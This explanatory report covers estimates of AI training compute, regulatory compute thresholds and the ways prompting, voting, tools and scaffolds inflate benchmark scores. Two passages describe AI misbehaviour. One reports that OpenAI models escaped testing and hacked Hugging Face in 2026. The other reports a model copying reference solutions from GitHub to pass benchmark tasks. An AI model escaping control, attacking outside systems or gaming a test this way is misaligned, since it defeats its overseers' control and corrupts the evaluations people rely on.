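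Errors can multiply when an outsider has to guess several inputs. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, partly by working back from what Anthropic charges for them. The estimate assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each one. After Anthropic released new information in December 2026, Nesov changed these to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens. The two calculations are:

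6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Each change looks modest, but together they cut the estimate to a quarter. Outsiders disagree even more about xAI. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some people credit the company with a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

An outside estimate of training compute is best read as a range. It may be precise enough to show that one model used ten times as much compute as another, but usually not that a model used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and so comes under a particular law.

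### Computation that a figure can leave out

Even a developer's own figure may cover only part of the compute used to develop a model. Most published estimates count only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 for three reasons. The research linking compute to performance measures pretraining compute. Later training was small, usually about 1% of the pretraining total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Later training is also hard to track because many companies adapt the same model repeatedly.

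The second reason is weaker than it was, since developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning. Each token of an attempted answer takes about eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and the usual six to train on it. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating and training on a trillion tokens of attempted answers would take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the omitted compute would equal about 7% of the pretraining compute. With ten times as many attempts, it would equal about two-thirds. The effect on capability can also be out of proportion to the compute used. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

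Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training, such as the reworded passages in Kimi K2's training data. The formula 6ND includes the compute used to train on this text but omits the compute used to generate it. That omitted compute can be large if the generating model is big and the developer discards most of its output.

Distillation creates a wider gap between a model's reported training compute and the computation behind its abilities. A smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, which gives it some of the larger model's ability for much less computation. If a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and 2 × 10²⁵ to train a small one that learns from it, the small model's figure excludes the 3 × 10²⁶. A rival trying to match the small model without a larger one to learn from might need far more than 2 × 10²⁵.

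Training-compute figures usually leave out failed runs and experiments as well. This makes sense for measuring how much computation the released model received, since they add nothing directly to it, but it is misleading for estimating what a company needs to compete. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that only 40% of the computing used for AI in 2025 and 2026 would go into training released models, with the rest going to experiments, running models for customers and other work.

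### The legal lines at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Governments needed a way to identify the most powerful models before anyone had tested them, so they used training compute. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That was about twice the estimated compute of the largest model of that year, Google's Gemini Ultra. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in state law.

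The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51(2) of its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have capabilities that pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

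California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The two laws also differ in which operations they count toward the total.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53, as enacted |
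|---|---|---|
| Line | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
| Work included | Activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications |
| Effect of crossing it | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest | Status as a frontier model, with extra duties for large developers |

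The EU wording comes from Recital 111, an explanatory passage that guides how officials read the Act. It mentions synthetic data, which SB 53 does not. Both definitions include more than pretraining compute, so a developer that follows Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute could report a total below the legal threshold for a model that exceeds it.

New York and Illinois have also enacted oversight of frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Separately, it would have counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation cost more than $5 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies to cover as a question California still has to settle as it implements SB 53.

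### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a lead author of the 2020 scaling study, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. This gave outsiders a rare chance to compare their estimates with a company's own account. The models below that level include some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

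The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, and that some of the models used well under 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). In a later post, which backslashN relays, McCandlish confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

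The confirmation rules out the simplest explanation for the low figures, that Anthropic had left out the later training stages. It also makes the figures easier to compare with the compute threshold in SB 53, which includes those stages. Most of the 2026 Claude models appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, but Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

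Much remains unknown:

- Anthropic did not name the models that exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP or say how many there were. "Most" could mean six in ten or nine in ten.
- It gave no figure for any single model. A total below 10²⁶ could be 9 × 10²⁵ or less than 10²⁵, so the statement does not show which models, if any, fall below the EU's line.
- It did not explain whether the totals include the computation used to write synthetic data, or a share of the computation in any larger model that helped to train a smaller one.
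- The statement covers one company. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals but acknowledged that it cannot see their data.

Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, that Opus 5.5 may have too, and that several Opus 4 models used less. These are informed guesses, and he later concluded that his earlier estimate for Opus 4 was about four times too high. He also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the training total for Opus 4.8 alone would understate the computation behind it.

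Anthropic has an interest in how people read the disclosure, since a reputation for efficiency is valuable to an AI company. But the disclosure also weakens a legal exemption that benefits Anthropic, and McCandlish cited it in arguing for a stricter rule. An outsider can reasonably accept the general claim and should lower older estimates for Claude models. Applying the same reduction to OpenAI or Google without separate evidence would be a mistake.

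### How quickly the same capability takes less compute

Developers keep finding better training methods, better data and better model designs, so the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, and used the scale to estimate this rate. They found a gain of roughly six times a year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take:

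- 10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year
- 10²⁶ ÷ 36 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years

The second figure is roughly the compute Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K2. At this rate, the compute needed to match a model's capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. By then, a model just above California's threshold could be matched by one below the EU's.

The sixfold figure is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues describe it as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. In 2024, an earlier team led by Anson Ho estimated that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Its 95% confidence interval ran from about five months to 14. Small differences in the yearly rate become large ones when they compound:

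| Estimated rate | After one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) | After three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold each year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Halving every 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Halving every 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

Over three years, the fastest and slowest rates lead to estimates that differ by a factor of more than 35. The two studies also measured different things, since later training can improve a model's benchmark scores without making it any better at predicting text. The newer estimate is closer to what readers of a model announcement care about, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In their data, Claude models did better than the capability scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved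 images.

Errors in compute estimates can also distort the efficiency estimate. Researchers have to use outside estimates for many closed models, and Anthropic now says those for Claude are generally too high. If outsiders have overestimated the compute for recent models by more than for older ones, efficiency has improved faster than the published rate. If they have overestimated both equally, the rate is unaffected.

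The arithmetic also assumes that new methods work equally well at every scale, which may not be true. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where a mixture-of-experts design might save only about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. In actual measurements, Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of sparse models grew with the compute budget. A gain measured in the largest runs may therefore shrink in smaller ones, so matching today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in two years could take more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

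### The dispute over compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. They think regulators should then use the examination to decide which safeguards a model needs. They grant that capability tests and direct estimates of risk would be better guides, but those take longer and cost more, and a regulator needs a filter that works before a model exists. They also expected efficiency gains to weaken thresholds gradually, leaving time to adjust them.

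A sixfold gain each year would reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability by 97% in two years, about the time a legislature may need to pass and implement a law, so the word "gradually" is hard to defend. Heim and Koessler's narrower point still holds, because a model above the compute threshold probably deserves scrutiny, but a model below it may deserve scrutiny just as much.

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the company then asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI safety law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The law had not covered the attack, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10²⁶ compute threshold. That may be only part of the explanation,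 since SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly, and several kinds count only if someone dies or is injured.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because efficient training has kept more of its models below the present threshold. He wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. Lowering the threshold would help only for a while, because at the sixfold rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP after 15 months would be as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

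David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI adviser in 2025, objects that the lower threshold would cover the wrong companies. In October 2026, he criticised a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026), but allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

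Prices partly support the objection. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s costs between $14 million and $28 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Many companies spend less, though. Arcee AI's Trinity Large used about an eighth of that compute, and most startups build on other companies' models. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 would address much of the objection by exempting small companies from the heavier duties, however large their models. But it would also exempt a small company whose model was dangerous.

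Forecasts of how many models will exceed a fixed compute threshold also bear on Sacks's word "eventually". Kumar and Manning projected the total computing power available for AI, divided it between training and other uses, and spread the training share across models of different sizes according to past patterns. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from investment in the largest training run, the price of chips and the number of notable models released each year.

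| Forecast | Line | Date | Models above the line | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's come from a cautious and an aggressive scenario. In April 2025, an estimated total of about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and only two with more than 10²⁶, so both forecasts imply very rapid growth.

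They are less independent than they look, because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes many outside estimates of compute. Both also assume that the largest training runs will keep growing about four- to fivefold a year. Anthropic, a leading developer, disclosed that it made most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This casts some doubt on both the database and the growth assumption, so the counts of models above that threshold may be too high. However, Epoch AI counts a model and its further-trained versions as one (DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for instance), while a regulator might have to deal with each version separately.

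A threshold that rises with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a regulator would have to know the size of the largest run. If xAI has completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would now be 10²⁶ or higher. If the larger estimate is wrong and no other company has gone much beyond 10²⁶, the threshold would be close to 10²⁵, and the rule would cover many more models.

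Some proposals for international agreements also include compute limits, with inspectors monitoring large groups of chips to prevent secret training. On LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for such plans, because a smaller cluster is easier to hide. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. Training would take more than three months on the 30,000 H100s in the earlier example.

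## How prompts, repeated attempts and tools change a benchmark score

A model's benchmark score, unlike its parameter count or training compute, depends on how the tester asks the questions. A well-documented example is from December 2023, when Google announced its Gemini models. *Gemini*, Google's technical report, gives a score of 90.04% on the MMLU exam for the largest version, Gemini Ultra, compared with the previous record of 86.4%, held by OpenAI's GPT-4. Google also described Gemini Ultra as the first model to outperform human experts on the exam, whose level the exam's creators put at 89.8%.

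Google and OpenAI tested their models differently. OpenAI used a 5-shot prompt, which shows the model five solved questions before the real one, and took a single answer. Google labelled its score "CoT@32", meaning that the model wrote out its reasoning (its "chain of thought") before answering and worked through each question 32 times. With a 5-shot prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, 2.7 points below GPT-4.

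### How CoT@32 worked

Google called its method uncertainty-routed chain of thought. It has four steps for each question:

1. The model answers the question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The tester counts how many attempts ended in each answer.
3. If the share of attempts that agree on the most common answer is above a preset threshold, that answer stands.
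4. Otherwise, the tester ignores all 32 attempts and uses the answer the model considers most likely when it responds without written reasoning.

With a threshold of 20 votes, for example, the answer would be B if B got 23 votes, but the question would go to the fallback if B got 14, C got 11 and D got 7. Google reasoned that a chain of thought may do more harm than good when a model's attempts disagree. It set the threshold separately for each model, using validation questions that do not count towards the final score.

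The report gives results for both models under four methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot prompt, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% (reported by OpenAI) | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 chains of thought, vote only | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| 32 chains of thought, vote with fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra by 2.75 |

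Gemini Ultra led under only one method, which Google had devised and used for its headline score. It also passed the human-expert mark only under that method.

The last step added five points to Gemini Ultra's score, although neither voting nor direct answers had scored above 85% alone. This can happen only if the two approaches fail on different questions. As an invented example, suppose the attempts disagreed on a fifth of the questions, where the vote was right 49% of the time and the direct answer 74%. Using the direct answer on those questions would raise the score there by 25 points, and the overall score by five. Gemini Ultra must have had some gap of this kind. GPT-4 gained nothing from the same step.

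Google published both 5-shot scores in its main results table and compared the methods in an appendix. It also ran GPT-4 with the 32-attempt method, and Gemini Ultra still scored higher. The report therefore supports the claim that Gemini Ultra was better when each model had 32 attempts and a suitable voting rule, but not that it was better when giving a single answer, which is what most people get when they ask a chatbot a question.

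The problem was worse in Google's publicity. A company blog post compared Gemini Ultra's best score with GPT-4's 5-shot score. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) objected that this "was not a controlled comparison".

### Microsoft's 90.10% for GPT-4

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, soon responded by finding a better way to prompt GPT-4. It started from *Medprompt*, a method its researchers had developed for medical exams. For each new question, Medprompt finds similar questions with known answers and adds them to the prompt as examples, along with reasoning GPT-4 has written for them. It then asks the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and combines the results. The shuffling cancels out any tendency to favour a particular position, such as option A.

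In Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*, GPT-4 scored 86.4% with a 5-shot prompt, 89.1% with five Medprompt calls per question and 89.56% with 20. Microsoft then added simpler prompts and a rule for choosing between the two sets of answers, based partly on GPT-4's confidence in each. With these additions, called Medprompt+, GPT-4 scored 90.10%, just above Gemini Ultra's 90.04%, and the whole exercise took "just a couple of days".

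The new comparison was also unequal. Microsoft compared GPT-4's score under Medprompt+, which it had designed around GPT-4, with Gemini Ultra's score under Google's method. It gave no score for Gemini Ultra under Medprompt+. Medprompt+ also used confidence scores that OpenAI did not yet offer to ordinary customers. GPT-4's lead of 0.06 points was no more than ten questions on an exam of about 16,000.

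Microsoft had also tested a newer GPT-4 than the one behind OpenAI's original results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Microsoft reported 68.4% for GPT-4 with a simple prompt, while Google had measured 52.9%. Chan read Microsoft's code and found that scores like this came from the newer GPT-4 Turbo, not from special prompting. Medprompt raised the MMLU score, but prompting did not account for all of Microsoft's results.

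Still, the exchange shows how much prompting could matter. Better prompting raised GPT-4's score by 3.7 points, slightly more than Google's headline lead of 3.6 points over GPT-4.

### The same prompt for every model

Mai and Liang, at Stanford University, tried to remove such differences by giving 25 models the full MMLU exam with the same five solved examples for each subject. They published every prompt and answer. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, four points below OpenAI's figure, and Claude 2.1 scored 73.5%, compared with the 78.5% Anthropic had reported. All eight closed models scored between 1.4 and 5 points lower than their developers had reported. Of the 17 open-weight models, 13 scored slightly higher.

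This may be partly because anyone can rerun an open-weight model, so an inflated score is easier to catch. Mai and Liang also point out that OpenAI and Google had tested versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, that outsiders could not use. The differences were large enough to change rankings. Claude 2.1 led Mixtral 8x22B by 0.9 points in the developers' figures but trailed it by 4.3 points in the Stanford test.

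Giving every model the same prompt also causes problems, because models respond to it differently. Claude 3 tended to answer in full sentences when the test required a single letter, so Mai and Liang had to give it an extra instruction. Chan notes that PaLM, the predecessor of PaLM 2, often did worse when asked to reason step by step, although the technique helps most models. A uniform test is better for comparing models under known conditions. A tester who wants to find out the most a model can do has to adapt the prompt to that model, and should then make a similar effort for the other models in the comparison.

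OpenAI announced GPT-4o in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), less than two weeks after the Stanford results. According to Chan, the announcement compared GPT-4o's MMLU score with chain of thought, 88.7%, to other models' scores without it. With the same method as the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. The chart's caption disclosed that GPT-4o had used chain of thought but did not make clear that the other models had not.

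### One attempt, the best of several, or a vote

When a model attempts each question more than once, the tester needs a rule for turning the attempts into a score. The choice of rule can affect the score more than the difference between two models does. The table shows the score under each rule for a question that a model answers correctly in five of six attempts.

| Usual label | What counts as success | Score on this question |
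|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt is right | 83% |
| pass@4 | At least one of four attempts is right | 100% |
| cons@6 or maj@6 | The most common of six answers is right | 100% |
| pass^4 | All four of four attempts are right | 33% |

For best-of-k scoring, the second row, testers usually collect more attempts than they need and calculate the chance of at least one success. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* gives the standard formula:

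pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts collected, c is the number that were right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. A model that succeeds once in six attempts has a single-attempt score of 17% and a best-of-four score of 67%.

Best-of-k scoring assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. That assumption is reasonable for a program that a user can test or a proof that a computer can check, but much less reasonable for medical advice.

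An early attempt at ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, shows how much a score can rise when a model makes many attempts and a reliable check selects among them. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in ordinary use. The 2024 post *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes having the model write thousands of small programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples. This raised the score to 50% on the public test set. The two scores may not come from identical puzzles, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

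### When voting helps

Majority voting needs no check, because the tester simply takes the most common answer. Whether it helps depends on what the model tends to answer. Take a question with two possible answers, on which each attempt has an independent chance p of being right. The chance that at least three of five votes are right is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 60%, this comes to 68%. If p is 40%, it comes to 32%. With 65 votes, the two figures become about 95% and 5%. Voting therefore makes a model more reliable on questions it usually gets right and less so on questions it usually gets wrong. An exam with 80 questions of the first type and 20 of the second would give an average of 56% for single attempts and 61% for five votes. (With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common.)

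xAI relied on this type of scoring when it launched Grok 3 in February 2025. The charts in *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) included results from a vote among 64 attempts per question. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, Grok 3 scored 93.3% by this method and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored 90.8%. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, had scored 86.6% with single attempts.

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that Grok 3 scored 77.3% and Grok 3 mini 82% on single attempts, both below the OpenAI model. An OpenAI employee complained about the comparison, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that the company was following OpenAI's own practice. Even if that was true, the comparison was still unequal. Like Google, xAI had also published the single-attempt scores, so readers could find them if they looked beyond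 the tallest bars in the chart.

### OpenAI's o3 at two prices

More attempts cost more money, and a headline score seldom shows how much. In December 2024, OpenAI let the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI test a preview of its o3 model at two levels of computation. The results appeared in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
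| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The larger run used about 172 times as much computation and solved about 12 more puzzles, so each additional solution cost roughly $38,000. ARC Prize, which had paid people about $5 per puzzle, still called the result a genuine breakthrough. That was fair, since even the cheaper setting scored far above GPT-4o's 5%. However, OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not know how much of the gain came from that.

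The version of o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different model from the one that scored 87.5%, and it had less computation available for each answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium on the same set of puzzles.

At high effort, the released model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given a score of about 30%. An announcement could have reported 82%, close to the preview's best, even though the model tended to finish easier puzzles first. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because neither figure was a sound measure of the model.

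### Consistency across attempts

The strictest rule in the earlier table, pass^k, counts a question as correct only if every attempt succeeds. Under this rule, the five best models on *Humanity's First Exam* averaged 86%, compared with 96–98% on single attempts. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question and calculated the chance of 16 successes in a row, four for each of the four variants in a group.

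Small differences on single attempts became much larger under the strict rule. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single attempts (97.8% to 91.2%) and by 29.4 points under the strict rule (92.4% to 63.0%). Refusals explain a small part of the larger gap, since Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its strict score by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. That makes sense for a customer who needs an answer, but a refusal is weak evidence about whether the model could have given one.

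The strict rule also separates questions a model nearly always gets wrong from those it gets wrong only sometimes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, with a 97.8% chance of success each time, it would have completed 16 attempts without a mistake only about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, which neither voting nor asking again can fix. The other half came from questions with mixed results, where a vote would help if the right answer was the most common one.

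People would not get perfect scores either. Four people tried one question from each group, and on average each person got 91% right. All four were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three people solved. The human and model figures are not directly comparable, because asking four people once is different from asking one model four times. But a strict score of 86% does not mean that a model is less dependable than a person.

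### Reasoning effort

Elaborate prompts matter less than they did in 2023 because developers have built similar techniques into the models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did very well on medical exams without Medprompt. Microsoft attributed this to strategies that the model now applied while answering, in its Medprompt retrospective *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*. Users can often choose how much such models reason by selecting a setting such as "low" or "high".

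Raising the reasoning effort setting affects some benchmark scores more than others. OpenAI published scores for the released o3 at different settings in *simple-evals*, a collection of its test code and results. Between low and high effort, the MMLU score rose only from 92.8% to 93.3%, while the score on the GPQA science questions rose from 78.6% to 83.4%. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, the score fell slightly, from 49.4% to 48.6%. Longer reasoning can help a model work out an answer, but it does little when the model cannot recall the fact it needs.

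Kelly and colleagues found a similar split in newer models. When they lowered the effort setting of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about images.

Changing the effort setting can also reverse a ranking. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% under the strict rule, nine points above the older GPT-6 Astra. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell by at least 18 points, to about 74% or less, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 2.5 points, to about 81%. A company that planned to use low effort but relied on the headline scores would have chosen the model that scored lower at that setting.

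A setting's name is a poor guide to how much reasoning a model does. At the "xhigh" setting, GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 reasoning tokens per question, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon used 9,852. The two companies count tokens differently, but that probably explains only part of the 48-fold difference. Cost or time per task is a better basis for comparison.

### Tools

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% "with tools" on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. Tools such as web search let a model look up what it does not know, and running code lets it calculate reliably. The score therefore measures how well the model does research as well as what it knows, which is often what a user wants, but it is not comparable to a score that another model got without tools.

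In results from July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on the exam without tools, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% in a version where several copies worked together, according to Scientific American. The multiple-agent version cost $300 a month and the regular one $30, so most subscribers did not have the product with the highest score. The gain from tools could be larger for a newer model, or it could be smaller because a model that already knows more has less to look up.

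High scores on this test are hard to interpret because errors in the answer key can make a model lose points for correct answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, cites an outside estimate that about 30% of the test's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

Internet access can also raise a score, because the model may find the test's solutions online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that took a benchmark of 731 real programming tasks and copied the reference solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks. The other 114 had accounted for almost 16 percentage points of its total score. The revised benchmark blocks all outside sites while the model works and grades the result in a separate, clean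 copy of the system.

### Scaffolds

On long tasks, a model works through a scaffold, the software that selects what the model sees, runs its commands, returns the results and determines when to stop. Scaffolds differ in quality, and developers often test their models in their own scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of how scaffolds change scores. On the original SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. The six leading models ranged only from 41.0% to 45.9% in the standard scaffold, so changing the scaffold made about twice as much difference as switching from the worst of those models to the best.

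Zhang and colleagues argue that this is common, and that for long tasks the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does. Their examples are striking, but they chose them to support a position, and they limit the claim to models of similar strength, which by definition differ little. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites a study in which changing the model within a fixed scaffold changed the success rate by a factor of two to three. The findings are compatible, since a scaffold can easily determine which of two similar models scores higher but is less likely to make a weak model outperform a much stronger one.

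The effect also varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar model rankings remained when the scaffold changed, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The result was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. Both estimates are uncertain, and the second could plausibly be as high as 0.58. Changing the scaffold also changed which tasks a model solved, sometimes with little effect on its total score. A model can therefore become worse at the task a customer needs while its overall score stays about the same.

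Some reported scaffold effects may be partly chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. But the noise in a single run was about 0.133, or two tasks, so the paper treats the result as a rough estimate. An announcement that credits a new scaffold with a gain of this size should give the number of tasks and repeated runs.

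The scaffold sometimes has little effect on accuracy. Dan and colleagues found that it affected cost more than accuracy for two open-weight models on the revised SWE-Bench Pro. They also list the scaffold and effort setting beside every score, which helps readers see when models were tested under different settings. On the 51 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 92.2%, a gap of three tasks. Both ran in Claude Code, but Opus 5 ran at "xhigh" effort and Fable 5.1 at "high". A reader cannot tell from those results alone whether Opus 5 is the better programmer or scored higher because of its higher effort setting.

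## How the choice of tests, rivals and model versions shapes a comparison

A developer can test every model with the same prompts, tools and effort settings and still publish a misleading table, because it also chooses the rivals, the tests, the version of each model and what counts as a good result. Readers can check all four choices without running a test.

### Which rival

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it published a table in which the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4 by 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, 15 on the GPQA science questions and 7 on the MATH competition problems. But the GPT-4 figures came from OpenAI's March 2023 announcement, as Chan points out, and OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo.

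Claude 3 Opus loses much of its lead when compared with the newer GPT-4 Turbo. Opus scored 60.1% on MATH, while Microsoft had measured 68.4% for GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo did better on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both models and was competitive on the others.

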